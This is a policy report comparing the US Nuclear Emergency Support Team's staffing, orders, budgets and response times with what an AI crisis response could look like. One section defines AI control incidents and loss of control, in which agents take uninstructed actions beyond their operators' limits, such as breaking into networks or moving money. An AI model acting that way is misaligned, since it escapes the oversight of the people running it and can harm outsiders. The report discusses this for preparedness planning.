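# Nuclear emergency response teams as a model for AI crisis response

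## What the nuclear teams are and why they are compared with AI response

The Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST) is the US government's reserve of scientists, engineers and technicians for emergencies that involve nuclear weapons or radioactive material. The Department of Energy runs it, but most of its members hold other jobs, many of them at the department's research laboratories, and take turns on call. They might search a city for a hidden bomb, or tell a governor how much radiation has escaped from a reactor. Governments face a similar staffing problem with artificial intelligence, because a serious AI incident could require specialist knowledge within hours, and most of the people who have it work for a handful of companies.

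### The Energy Department and its laboratories

NEST belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* describes NNSA as a semiautonomous agency within the Energy Department. NNSA maintains the country's nuclear weapons, works to prevent their spread, supplies reactors to the Navy and responds to nuclear and radiological emergencies.

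Many of the scientists NEST calls on work at national laboratories. The federal government owns nearly all of these, but contractors run them and employ the staff. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the weapons laboratories, where people know from their daily work how a bomb is put together. Others, such as Brookhaven on Long Island, do mainly civilian science and also supply NEST members. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team Capabilities* (2026), the order that now governs the teams, describes laboratory, plant and site personnel as "a significant element" of the response. Its predecessor, the department's *Departmental Nuclear Emergency Support Team Capabilities* (2022), states most clearly that NEST covers all of the department's radiological and nuclear emergency response, whether responders travel to the scene or help from a distance.

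Most NEST members serve alongside their ordinary jobs. NNSA (2024) gives the example of a physical scientist in its Los Alamos office who is also on call for accidents with radioactive material. *Nerds, ninjas, and neutrons* (Tilden and Boyd, 2023) describes laboratory volunteers who serve on "watch bills", rosters of people ready to go day or night. In WGCU's *Meet America's secret team of nuclear first responders*, NPR's Geoff Brumfiel likened the team to a volunteer fire department whose members hold high-level security clearances.

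Tilden and Boyd put NEST's annual budget at $260 million and call it a bargain. Both were NNSA officials, and Tilden ran the programme, so they are likely to view it favourably. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists about $531 million in fiscal year 2026 for a wider budget heading covering nuclear counterterrorism and incident response. The department requested about $686 million for 2027. Neither budget includes the weapons work that employs many of the experts between emergencies. NNSA's whole request for 2027 was more than $32 billion.

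### How NEST began

In 1974 a person using the name "Captain Midnight" threatened to set off a nuclear bomb in Boston unless the authorities paid $200,000. Scientists from the weapons laboratories set out to find it. According to Tilden and Boyd, people and equipment arrived at different airports, and the team had no power drills to install radiation detectors in its hastily rented vans. The scientists never entered the city, according to WGCU. The FBI left a bag of fake money at the drop site, nobody came for it, and officials concluded that the threat was a hoax.

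Hruby (2024), in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Remarks at Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST)*, recalled one of several threats, a letter from someone in Orlando who claimed to have a hydrogen bomb and wanted a million dollars. The government's contractors already had people who could recognise such a weapon, but the government had no reliable way of getting them and their instruments to the same place.

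The Boston response appalled President Gerald Ford. On 18 November 1974 Ernest Graves, head of military applications at the Atomic Energy Commission (a predecessor of the Energy Department), sent a memo making the commission's Nevada office responsible for finding and identifying lost or stolen nuclear weapons and "special nuclear materials", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. The office also had to handle nuclear bomb threats and threats to scatter radioactive material. The new unit was called the Nuclear Emergency Search Team.

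Official accounts disagree about which legal act created the team, but the evidence favors the memo. Hruby, who then headed NNSA, said that Ford amended the Atomic Energy Act to establish the team, and an NNSA brochure gives much the same account. However, a copy of the memo survives in the National Security Archive, a research collection of declassified documents, and Tilden and Boyd write that Congress did not learn of the unit for three years. Congress could hardly have amended the Act to create a team it did not know about. NNSA itself now asks its teams to mark 18 November as "NEST Day".

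Graves could create the team with a memo because the commission already controlled the laboratories' contracts. No US agency has that kind of control over the companies that train AI models.

Several parts of today's NEST are older than the memo. Scientists first developed aerial radiation surveys to study bomb tests. The Accident Response Group grew out of the response to "Broken Arrows", the military's term for accidents with US nuclear weapons. Tilden and Boyd count more than 30 of these between 1945 and 1980. The Radiological Assistance Program (RAP) dates from the late 1950s, when reactors and medical isotopes were becoming more common and local authorities needed advice on accidents involving them. NEST absorbed these units after President Jimmy Carter created the Energy Department in 1977.

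By 2002 "search" described only part of the job, and the Search Team was renamed the Support Team. According to the NNSA brochure, the change was meant to stress partnership with other departments. The new name also fits the team's limited authority. Tilden and Boyd call NEST "fundamentally an advisory organ": it gives scientific advice to the officials in charge, and in a terrorist case it would be one of several agencies involved and would not have operational command.

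### The parts of NEST

NNSA lists 19 programmes under the NEST name and puts the full number of response assets and programmes at more than 20. Some handle training, policy or communications. The parts that matter most in an emergency are these:

- The Radiological Assistance Program sends regional teams, usually the first federal specialists to reach a radiological incident.
- The Aerial Measuring System flies radiation detectors over an area to find and map contamination. It has two helicopters and three fixed-wing aircraft.
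- The Accident Response Group judges whether a damaged US nuclear weapon is safe to move and helps to recover it.
- The Joint Technical Operations Team helps with nuclear or radiological devices, including how to disable them. It draws on experts from across NNSA's laboratories and plants, as NNSA explained in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA Elite Unit Marks 20 Year Anniversary*.
- The Consequence Management Program measures and limits harm after a known or suspected release of radioactive material. Department of Energy slides put its full field team at 50 to 100 people.
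- The National Atmospheric Release Advisory Center, at Lawrence Livermore, models where the wind will carry a release.
- The Radiation Emergency Assistance Center/Training Site advises medical staff who treat radiation injuries. It also trains first responders, according to the Department of Energy's *Emergency Response Resources*.
- Home teams stay at their laboratories and analyse the data that field teams send back.

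RAP teams combine federal and contractor staff. According to NNSA's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST)/Radiological Assistance Program (RAP) Overview Briefing* (2024), RAP has about 305 members across the country, with about 25 laboratory staff in each region. A standard team has eight people. A federal team leader represents the department, a team captain manages the contractor staff, and a team scientist assesses the data. The rest are health physics personnel, who take measurements and know how to protect people from radiation.

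The home teams give a small group in the field access to many more experts. In NEST's early years, responders attached slow-scan fax machines to pay phones and sent drawings of a suspect device to an Energy Department office in Maryland, which relayed them to the laboratories. Responders now send images over classified networks, and weapons experts advise them in real time. One home team, Triage, identifies the material present from the energy patterns that portable radiation detectors record. NNSA (2008) described the team's analysts as physicists, chemists and engineers from the weapons laboratories, on call around the clock. This remote support is probably the part of NEST closest to what an AI emergency would need, since most of the evidence would be logs and other computer records, which experts with access can examine from anywhere.

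### What would count as an AI emergency

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) defines one kind of AI emergency. It is voluntary guidance from three US agencies: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to pursue a goal on their own. The agencies write "SI", for super intelligence, where most people would write "AI".

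An AI control incident, which the agencies call an "SI control incident", occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by their operator. These limits, explicit or implicit, define the task or preserve human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an agent carries out a command that an attacker hid in a web page, the agencies class the action as instructed, so it would not be the primary cause of a control incident. An incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

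The agencies also distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being told to. But an agent can also cause a control incident without a break-in, for example by moving money or operating machinery without permission, and network defenders would have only some of the skills needed to deal with it.

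An operator might end a control incident in minutes by shutting the agents down. "Loss of control" usually means something much worse. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covers AI systems operating outside anyone's control where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

A government would also have to deal with people who use AI to do harm. Carey (2026) reported that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had tested four major chatbots and obtained plans for mass-casualty and power-grid attacks. The agencies' definition excludes such misuse because the systems did what the user asked. The response to a real plot would fall mostly to police, intelligence officers and specialists in the weapon concerned. AI experts would help establish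 what a system had produced and for whom.

An emergency can also begin before anyone has done anything wrong. A company testing a new model might discover that it can help design a dangerous pathogen, or break into well-defended networks. Officials would then have to judge how real the ability was, who should know about it and whether the company could safely go on using the model. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* notes that no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. (The Future Society is a nonprofit that works on AI emergency preparedness.)

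NEST's work has rough counterparts to all of these. A control incident is something like an accident with a weapon or a reactor, and misuse is something like nuclear extortion. The discovery of a dangerous capability is a weaker match for how NEST scientists judge whether a threat is credible. In 1975, for example, an extortionist demanded $30 million and claimed to have hidden a nuclear bomb in New York. Tilden and Boyd write that investigators took notice because the drawing enclosed with the letter showed some knowledge of nuclear physics.

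### The case for the comparison, and its rivals

The US government's AI testing and standards centre, part of NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 NIST (2025) announced that the institute was becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research on commercial systems.

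The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI companies' models, which is a different job from emergency response, and it is small compared with those companies. After the Commerce Department transformed the centre in 2025, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in the group's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that lawmakers still had to ensure the centre had enough resources and authority.

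The developers of a frontier model usually know it best, and they hold much of the evidence. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that detection depends on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with little checking by outsiders. If a government hired its own experts and kept them only for emergencies, they would spend most of their time waiting, and their knowledge would quickly go out of date. NEST avoids this by leaving specialists in the jobs that keep them current and calling on them when something happens. A Senate committee concluded in 1996 that no other organisation could duplicate NEST, because the team relied on the weapons laboratories' science and field experience.

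The short time available strengthens the case for recruiting experts in advance. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have AI providers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so it could coordinate emergency containment. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum post from August 2026, gives priority to preserving evidence before a preferred explanation becomes the official account. An agency that began recruiting experts after such a notice would probably be too late for either task.

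The weak point in the comparison is who employs the experts. A nuclear laboratory scientist sent to a suspected bomb normally has no stake in how it got there, but an engineer from an AI company may be investigating a system that their own company or a competitor built and ran.

Writers on AI response have drawn on other fields more often than on NEST. NIST, NSA and CISA build their guidance on existing cybersecurity practice, and Apollo Research (2025), an AI safety organisation, uses the example of a company's cybersecurity team to explain why the definition of an AI incident should be neither too broad nor too narrow. Gruetzemacher compares automatic shutdown measures with trading halts on stock markets and the emergency shutdown of a reactor. The 24-hour proposal draws on incident rules in aviation, the life sciences and nuclear power. The Future Society contrasts AI with nuclear threats,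 for which verification systems exist.

These comparisons help with reporting, containment and inspection, but they are less useful for working out how a government can borrow another employer's specialists during a crisis, which NEST has done for half a century.

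## The rules that keep laboratory scientists on call

On 5 August 2026 the Department of Energy replaced the order that governs NEST with DOE Order 153.1B. Most of the new order's roughly twenty pages assign duties to federal officials. A three-page attachment, the Contractor Requirements Document, covers the laboratories and plants that contractors run for the department, and it allows the government to call on scientists it does not employ.

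Such an order binds the department's own staff directly. It binds a contractor only if the contract includes the attachment, and only as far as the contract provides. The contractor must also pass the requirements on to any subcontractors whose help NEST needs. Supplying emergency experts is therefore a condition of running a federal laboratory. A government that wanted AI companies to supply engineers on similar terms would have to write the obligation into a contract or a law.

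### Volunteers and their employers

Officials usually describe NEST's members as volunteers. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2025) uses the word for the scientists, engineers, emergency managers and technicians who join from laboratories, plants and other sites. Jacqueline Brandon, a physical chemist who scans for radioactivity from NEST's helicopters, told NPR in the WGCU report that she thought "sign me up right away" when she heard about the work. Still, NNSA does not assume it will have enough members, and it asks every NEST programme to review recruitment and retention each November.

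The employer has much less choice. Each laboratory that supports NEST must identify and train responders and maintain their equipment as part of its normal operations. It must have an implementation plan that includes the employees NEST might call, and someone must be able to receive a notification at any hour. The laboratory also writes procedures for operating under the federal training and deployment plans, and federal programme managers review those procedures. The federal plans set out how the NEST Director takes over leadership of contractor staff. When NEST trains or responds, the contractor must take part. The order has no express exception for a laboratory that wants to keep a scientist on another project.

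The order is less clear about individual scientists. It never describes responders as volunteers, and one clause requires contractor employees to "actively engage" in NEST's training and operations, which includes gaining and keeping a qualification. Read literally, that clause could apply to anyone on a laboratory's staff. Given how officials describe recruitment, it most likely means that scientists choose whether to join and then have a duty to serve when their turn comes. The order gives qualified responders no right to refuse a particular mission, and it sets no penalty for refusing one.

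A 2026 advertisement for a "NEST Readiness Coordinator" at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives some idea of how a laboratory carries out these duties day to day. The advertised salary was $82,140 to $100,608 a year, and the job called for knowledge of the department's order. The coordinator draws up the master roster of who is on call and who would deploy, based on the availability that responders' groups submit, and checks that each person's training is current before assigning a shift. The job also involves routine readiness checks and an inventory of pagers, mobile phones and Starlink satellite units. If a discrepancy might leave a gap in the roster, the coordinator reports it to someone more senior.

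Most of this clerical work would be the same for AI specialists. A list of willing experts is not much use in an emergency unless someone knows which of them are available and still qualified.

### Joining and staying qualified

The NEST Director sets the qualifications for responders, and the contractor must make sure its employees meet them. Field responders need medical clearance and the training to work safely in the conditions they are likely to face. Those eligible to go abroad also need a valid passport and current immunisations. Each contractor responder carries an identity card that reads "Emergency Response Official" in white letters on a red background, and the contractor must have the marking removed when the person leaves NEST.

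Anyone who may come into contact with classified material needs a security clearance, and the level depends on the role. Access to nuclear weapons or information about them requires a Q clearance, roughly the Energy Department's equivalent of Top Secret, and "Sigma" access, which covers particular categories of weapons data. Intelligence material requires further authorisation. Even Livermore's coordinator, whose work is mostly rosters and records, must have an active Q or Top Secret clearance when hired.

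These conditions are less of an obstacle for a weapons laboratory than they look, because many of its scientists need a Q clearance for their daily work. NEST can therefore draw on scientists the department has already vetted. Few AI companies are likely to have cleared so much of their staff, so a government that planned to show them intelligence during a crisis would have to start vetting well beforehand.

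Contractors must also ensure that each team member takes part in exercises, drills or training at intervals that NEST's planners set.

### Who is in command

The head of NNSA's Office of Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation appoints the NEST Director, who commands all of NEST's declared training events, exercises and operations. The Director approves each step towards sending a team. The new order names these steps without explaining them, but the Department of Energy's 2022 order gave definitions:

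- Alert: staff learn that officials are considering a mobilisation or deployment.
- Activate: people assemble at their home stations but do not travel, as when a home team starts work.
- Mobilise: people and equipment gather at a designated place, ready to leave.
- Deploy: they move to the site of the emergency.

The Director can activate the Nuclear Incident Team, a crisis group that sends responders and equipment where they are needed and supports them while they work. The team keeps senior officials informed and lets the Director control the operation. It also works with the department's wider emergency structure, which handles matters ranging from public statements to the effects on other federal sites. The Deputy Secretary settles any dispute over a NEST response that reaches the top of the department.

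The Director also takes over responsibility for the responders' safety and security from when they leave or activate at their home stations until they return or the response ends. Normally, a chemist's managers at the laboratory decide whether a task is safe enough. During a NEST operation, a federal official decides instead, so the laboratory does not have to approve each risk and the chemist does not get conflicting instructions from two managers. However, the laboratory remains responsible for security at training that it hosts or runs.

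The Director can delegate these powers in writing to a federal employee, a military officer on loan to the department or someone on temporary assignment to the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Contractor staff can still lead one another. In the Radiological Assistance Program, for example, health physics personnel take directions from the contractor's team captain, according to NNSA.

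The Director may depart from departmental directives and from NEST's plans and procedures when protecting life, critical infrastructure, property or strategic national interests requires an immediate decision. The Director must record the departure in writing within 24 hours and detail the circumstances that justified it. This power does not extend to acts of Congress or other agencies' rules. The order deals separately with one federal safety regulation, for cases in which NEST must quickly remove nuclear material from public circulation and needs somewhere to put it. The contractor at a departmental site may then use the regulation's existing emergency exception to depart from the site's approved safety requirements.

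Most of these powers concern NEST's own people. The main exception is that when a nuclear device, special nuclear material or classified components are involved, the senior departmental official with custody of the material at the scene can declare a "National Security Area" on non-federal land to protect classified information, equipment and the material.

Two other provisions could matter for AI. The Director may borrow people in the department who do not belong to NEST, if their office agrees, and they then work under the Director's authority. NEST may also support departmental missions outside its legal remit if it has skills that the rest of the department lacks. In principle, the Director could use the first provision to add a laboratory's computing specialists to a nuclear response, and the second to lend NEST's communications or logistics staff to an AI emergency at a national laboratory.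 Neither provision gives NEST a mandate to respond to AI incidents at private companies.

### Credit, injuries and liability

A laboratory manager who lends a scientist to NEST loses that person's work for a while and may be held responsible if the scientist gets hurt. The new order is meant to reduce both problems. Contractors should acknowledge NEST service in their employees' annual performance evaluations, and federal site managers have to do the same for their own staff. The wording is mild, with no promise of a bonus or promotion, but responders can cite the acknowledgment when they are compared with colleagues who spent the year publishing papers.

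The department assesses its contractors every year, partly on their safety and security records. Federal site managers must now remove from these assessments the effect of any injury or other incident involving response teams during NEST operations. Otherwise a laboratory that sent people into dangerous places could look less safe than one that sent nobody.

A serious accident could also lead to enormous claims for damages. The government can agree to bear them under Public Law 85-804, which lets agencies with national defence functions give contractors exceptional help. The order refers contractors to a 2016 edition of the Department of Energy's guidance on this. The 2009 edition, *Extraordinary Contractual Actions*, explains why contractors wanted more protection than they already had under the Price-Anderson Act, the main US law on nuclear liability. For an incident outside the United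 States, the Act then covered no more than $500 million, and only if the United States owned the nuclear material. It did not cover chemical or biological risks.

Only the Secretary of Energy can grant an indemnity of this kind, and a contractor normally has to apply at least 60 days before it needs the cover. That is too slow for an emergency, so the department has the Secretary approve a clause in advance and includes it in certain contracts. In an emergency, the President, the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary or an Under Secretary can then apply the clause to a specific activity in writing. The protection is never automatic, and the guidance strongly discourages approval after the fact.

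The typical indemnity clause covers work with nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological or explosive materials, facilities or devices. A laboratory team sent to contain AI agents on a company's servers would probably fall outside it. The law is more flexible than the clause. In the Department of Energy's *Indemnification for Contractors Engaged in Activities Responding to COVID-19* (2020), the Secretary authorised the same kind of indemnity for pandemic work that the department directed or approved. A Secretary might be able to authorise similar indemnity for an AI emergency if the work served national defence and the people doing it worked for a government contractor. An AI company without a suitable contract would need one before it could be indemnified.

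Indemnity protects the contractor, while responders and their families are covered separately by a federal scheme better known for compensating police officers and firefighters. Szymendera (2026), in *Public Safety Officers' Benefits (PSOB) and Public Safety Officers' Educational Assistance (PSOEA)*, puts the lump sum at $461,656 in fiscal year 2026 for a death or permanent and total disability resulting from an injury in the line of duty. The scheme covers members of the department's emergency response teams who are dealing with weapons of mass destruction or the immediate consequences of a radiological release. Spouses and children can also receive help with education costs, at $1,574 a month for full-time study. The amendments listed in the U.S. Code's *Public Safety Officers' Death Benefits* show that Congress extended the scheme to the department's contractors as well as its employees.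 AI responders would need such cover less, since they could do most of their work at a desk.

The order also classes NEST's federal and contractor members as "mission essential" and, as far as possible, exempts them from work stoppages. These include stoppages caused by a lapse in federal funding and safety stand-downs, when a site suspends work to deal with a hazard. The words "as far as possible" matter because the department can exempt members from an instruction to stay at home but cannot provide money that Congress has not approved.

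### What standing readiness costs

The order does not provide for on-call pay. Each contractor gives NNSA the information it needs to plan and budget for NEST work. That information goes into "work authorization statements", which set out the work the laboratory has agreed to do. The contractor then reports on its achievements, its shortcomings and the status of its funding. The government thus pays the laboratory to maintain a capability, and the laboratory pays the scientist. The laboratory's own rules presumably govern any extra pay for a night on call.

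The Department of Energy's budget request for 2027 has a separate line for nuclear incident response and NEST, within the wider heading for counterterrorism and incident response:

| Fiscal year | Nuclear incident response and NEST |
|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | $281.7 million |
| 2026, enacted | $268.0 million |
| 2027, requested | $321.4 million |

This is the best public estimate of what NEST's readiness costs, but it is rough. The budget line also funds training and equipment for FBI teams that would secure and disable weapons of mass destruction, and it excludes nuclear forensics, which has its own budget of $62.9 million in 2026. A separate line will fund secure rooms at a new NEST centre in Albuquerque. NNSA bought the building in fiscal year 2026 and intends to bring the home teams' operations together there. None of the figures shows how much of a responder's ordinary salary the government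 would have paid anyway.

The money is spread unevenly. In 2026 Livermore received $98.1 million from NEST's parent programme, Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation, while Brookhaven received $2.9 million. Those sums also pay for other work, including research on how terrorists might build a nuclear device, but judging by Brookhaven's share, a laboratory seems able to take part in the system without making emergency response a large part of its work.

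The parent programme already spends some of its money on AI. Its Nuclear Threat Science branch, for which the department requested $200.1 million in 2027, leads NNSA's work on how AI is changing the threat from weapons of mass destruction. The programme intends to develop and retain nuclear experts who can evaluate the nuclear and radiological knowledge of the most capable AI models, at the appropriate level of classification. This model testing means that some of the scientists NEST relies on are becoming familiar with AI models, but it does not provide anyone to respond when an AI system gets out of control.

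Budget requests are a poor guide to what NEST will receive. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) requested an increase of $89.8 million for NEST's parent programme, but Congress enacted $8.7 million less than the year before. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill for 2027 that would give NNSA as a whole 17 per cent less than it had requested. A reserve force is easy to cut in a quiet year, and an AI equivalent with no weapons programme behind it would probably be even easier to cut.

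### What changed in August 2026

The largest change from the 2022 order is in who commands NEST. Previously, the director of the Office of Nuclear Incident Response approved deployments, a Senior Response Official commanded the teams in the field, and a Federal Team Leader was responsible for the safety of everyone deployed. The Secretary of Energy could also send a Senior Energy Official to represent the whole department. The 2026 order gives the first three jobs to the NEST Director and does not mention a Senior Energy Official.

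This makes responsibility clearer, but it also changes who can depart from procedure. Under the old order, the Senior Response Official at the scene could do so, but had to report it in writing to the office director at headquarters within 24 hours. The authority now belongs to the NEST Director, so a leader in the field needs either a written delegation or a quick telephone call. The 24-hour limit remains, but the order no longer names anyone who must receive the written account. The Director has to keep the head of the parent office informed about all operations, which provides some oversight. The earlier arrangement was stricter because whoever broke the rule had to explain it to someone else. An AI response team with the power to override a company's procedures would need at least that requirement.

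Volunteers may also be sent to more dangerous places. In 2022 NEST trained and equipped its people for "permissive environments only", and policy was not to send them into conditions such as high-intensity conflict. The new order also calls for training and equipment for "uncertain" environments, including maritime ones and places with few facilities, and makes the Director responsible for accepting the risks after an assessment. Training may expose responders to similar hazards if NEST tells them early enough for their managers to assess the risk. The new extra protection for contractors' safety records makes more sense given these dangers. The rule on contractors' performance evaluations and the exemption from work stoppages are also new.

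The new order loosens some requirements. The 2022 order required each member of a contractor's team to take part in an exercise, drill or approved training event at least once every three years. NEST's planners now choose the interval. They could set a shorter one, but outsiders can no longer check compliance against a number in the order. The department has also replaced the requirement for a formal corrective action programme with a more general duty to track lessons and keep improving. Site managers used to identify a "volunteer cadre" in advance to supply extra experts for a very large emergency. The new order drops that arrangement for NEST and relies on the Director's power to borrow people.

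It is too early to know how much of this has reached the laboratories. Contracts that include the 2022 attachment keep it until the parties change them, so some responders may still be working under the older terms. Two of the three contractor pages in the published order still have "DRAFT" in the heading. Even a requirement that has been in force for years shows only what the department wants to happen. Both orders require contractors to keep their teams ready to respond, yet NNSA put off some NEST training in fiscal year 2026. According to the Department of Energy's latest budget request, NNSA does not expect to restore "full response readiness" until the middle of fiscal year 2027.

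## How quickly the teams can respond

The Department of Energy's 2026 order requires laboratories to keep their NEST teams ready, but it sets no deadline in hours. Response times must meet "interagency requirements", and contractors must be able to send people and equipment "within prescribed deployment guidelines". The order does not include those requirements or guidelines. The published times come from briefings, fact sheets and web pages, some nearly twenty years old.

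The published times also measure different things. A readiness time ends when a team is able to leave, a departure time when it sets off, and an arrival time when it reaches the scene. Some times are counted from notification, when the team gets the call, and others from activation, which may come later because headquarters first has to decide to use the team. For experts who stay at their laboratories, the useful measure is how soon people in the field get an answer.

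### Published response times

The current response-time figure for the Radiological Assistance Program (RAP) comes from NNSA's 2024 briefing. Burke's *Regional Response Assets, DOE's Radiological Assistance Program* (2022) gives the same figure. NNSA's *Radiological Assistance Program*, a web page archived in January 2009, and Wisconsin Emergency Management's *Federal Response Assets* (2017) give older figures.

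Two sources cover the consequence management teams. *Emergency Response Assets* is a current web page from the Nevada National Security Sites (NNSS), the former nuclear test site. The Nevada Site Office's *Federal Radiological Monitoring and Assessment Center Response Phases* is more detailed but dates from October 2008. The Federal Radiological Monitoring and Assessment Center (FRMAC) is a temporary joint centre that coordinates federal radiation measurements after a large release.

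NNSA's *Radiological Triage*, also archived in January 2009, gives response times for Triage, the home team that identifies radioactive material from detector readings. So does the U.S. Department of Energy's *Radiological TRIAGE* (2021), a set of briefing slides from 2013. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) breaks down how long it takes to plot where the wind will carry a release.

| Service | What the time measures | Published time | Source | Date |
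|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAP team | Notification to ready to leave | 2 hours in working hours, 4 hours otherwise | NNSA | 2024 |
| RAP team | Activation to arrival | Within 6 hours | NNSA | Archived 2009 |
| RAP team | Notification to arrival | Normally 4 to 6 hours | Wisconsin Emergency Management | 2017 |
| Consequence management field team | Notification to "prepared to respond" | 6 hours | NNSS | Current page |
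| First consequence management field team | Notification to departure | 4 hours | Nevada Site Office | 2008 |
| Second consequence management field team | Notification to departure | 12 hours | Nevada Site Office | 2008 |
| Extra consequence management staff | Notification to start of deployment | 24 hours | Nevada Site Office | 2008 |
| Full FRMAC | Request to operation | 24 to 36 hours | Wisconsin Emergency Management | 2017 |
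| Consequence management home team | Call-out to response | 1 hour in business hours, 2 hours otherwise | Nevada Site Office | 2008 |
| Triage | Receipt of data to start of analysis | Within 10 minutes | NNSA | Archived 2009 |
| Triage | Request to answer | 30 to 60 minutes | U.S. Department of Energy | 2013 |
| Atmospheric plot, supported site | Receipt of information to first plot | From 5 minutes | NNSS | Current page |
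| Atmospheric plot, other site | Time to deliver a plot | About 1 to 2 hours | NNSS | Current page |
| Atmospheric plot checked by staff | Time to produce the plot | 30 to 60 minutes | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | 2024 |

NNSA used to publish an arrival time for RAP and now publishes a readiness time. It gives no reason for the change, but arrival time depends heavily on distance. According to NNSA (2023), the region based in Albuquerque covers Arizona, New Mexico, Texas, Oklahoma and Kansas. If a team there took the full four hours to get ready at night, the old six-hour standard would leave it two hours to reach Houston, which is tight even by air.

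The response times for consequence management are harder to reconcile. In 2008 the first field team had to be "wheels up" within four hours, but NNSS now describes a single team that is prepared to respond within six. NNSA may have relaxed the standard or merged the teams. Six hours is the safer figure to use today, and it excludes travel time.

The five-minute figure for an atmospheric plot is still in use, but it dates from at least 2009, when NNSA published it in the same words. It applies only to sites with a direct link to the National Atmospheric Release Advisory Center at Livermore. The quickest plots are the roughest. Livermore's slides describe a simple local model that takes one or two minutes and an automated three-dimensional plot that takes 10 to 15. Staff check a more refined version within the hour, and a version adjusted to match field measurements follows in less than two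 hours.

Operations staff at NARAC, the Livermore centre, answer the telephone from 7:30 am to 4:15 pm Pacific time on weekdays. At other times a duty officer passes the request to on-call staff, who ring back in about 10 minutes. A plot that arrives within five minutes at night must therefore come from the automated system.

### Who is on a RAP team

The standard RAP team has eight members. The leader is the only federal employee, a captain oversees the contractor staff and a scientist handles the data. The other five are health physics staff, who take measurements, search for radioactive material, collect samples and help decontaminate the team and its equipment. NNSA changes the size of the team to suit the event.

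An older, undated NNSA fact sheet, *Radiological Assistance Program (RAP)*, describes a team of seven that included four health physics staff and a public information officer but no team scientist. NNSA had added the scientist by 2018, and the current briefing no longer lists the information officer. A team could also deploy with as few as two people, as long as one was the federal leader.

Tech Briefs' *The Hidden Fight Against Radiological and Nuclear Threats* describes a RAP scientist named Jessica as one of only a few full-time members. That helps explain why the readiness time doubles outside working hours, when people have to come in from home.

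### Regions and membership

RAP now has seven numbered regions and a separate team for the Washington, DC, area. Older sources give different totals because NNSA has reorganised the programme. NNSA's 2018 brochure, *Radiological Assistance Program*, lists nine regions, in which Washington, DC, is Region 0 and Richland, in Washington State, is Region 8. Burke's 2022 briefing shows Regions 1 to 8 and puts the capital's team under a separate search programme. The map in NNSA's *RAP Regions* (2023) shows that Richland had joined Idaho Falls in Region 6 by February 2023. NNSA's July 2024 map, also titled *Radiological Assistance Program*, shows the same arrangement.

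NNSA counted RAP teams at 12 laboratories, plants and sites in December 2023, which is more than the number of regions.

Burke put the membership at about 240 in May 2022, and NNSA's March 2024 briefing put it at about 305. The later figure is the better one to use, but recruitment may not explain all of the increase. Both briefings give about 25 laboratory staff per region. The eight regions in 2022 would have had about 200 laboratory staff, leaving 40 federal leaders, managers and coordinators, a plausible five per region. The seven regions in 2024 would have had only about 175, leaving 130 people unexplained. Either the figure of 25 is out of date or the new total includes groups that the old one left out, such as the Washington team.

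### From a telephone call to a large deployment

A request for help does not always lead to a deployment. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Radiological Response Programs* describes support ranging from technical advice by telephone to sending trained people and equipment. In one case Jessica described to Tech Briefs, a woman bought a watchmaker's old desk on Craigslist and found items inside marked with the radiation symbol. She called the laboratory, and a team went to her house and found radium dials and thorium welding rods.

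A small team may be enough even when the suspected material is unusual. FRMAC (2026) reported that a Florida hospital had removed a pacemaker implanted in Kyiv in 1992 and thought it might contain Soviet plutonium. The regional RAP programme sent a few people to examine it. They detected no radiation, and the consequence management home team used the pacemaker's markings to identify it as a model with an ordinary battery.

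For larger emergencies, Burke describes three levels of response. A regional response uses local RAP teams with remote support from the laboratories. A national response adds specialised teams, an advance party and RAP teams from several regions. If that is not enough, NNSA can add more RAP teams and a "reserve corps". This may be the volunteer cadre that the 2026 order dropped for NEST.

The consequence management teams also arrived in stages under the 2008 plan. The first had 31 people and only 2,500 pounds of equipment so that it could leave quickly. It helped officials decide whether residents should evacuate or stay indoors, and could work around the clock for up to 72 hours. The second brought 32 more people and 39,000 pounds of equipment, and identified areas that people might have to leave for a long time. Later arrivals concentrated on water, crops and livestock. A government could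 organize its AI crisis response similarly, sending a few people early to help with urgent decisions and leaving the slower investigation to a larger group.

### How many sites RAP could cover

By NNSA's figures, RAP has 305 members, enough to field roughly 38 teams of eight at once. If each site needs two teams working 12-hour shifts, those teams could cover 19 sites around the clock.

That is an upper limit, because it assumes that every member is available, with nobody travelling or resting, and that the programme has a leader, captain and scientist for each of the 38 teams. It also assumes that the regional managers and the equipment and training coordinators would go into the field, although some would probably have to stay behind to run the response.

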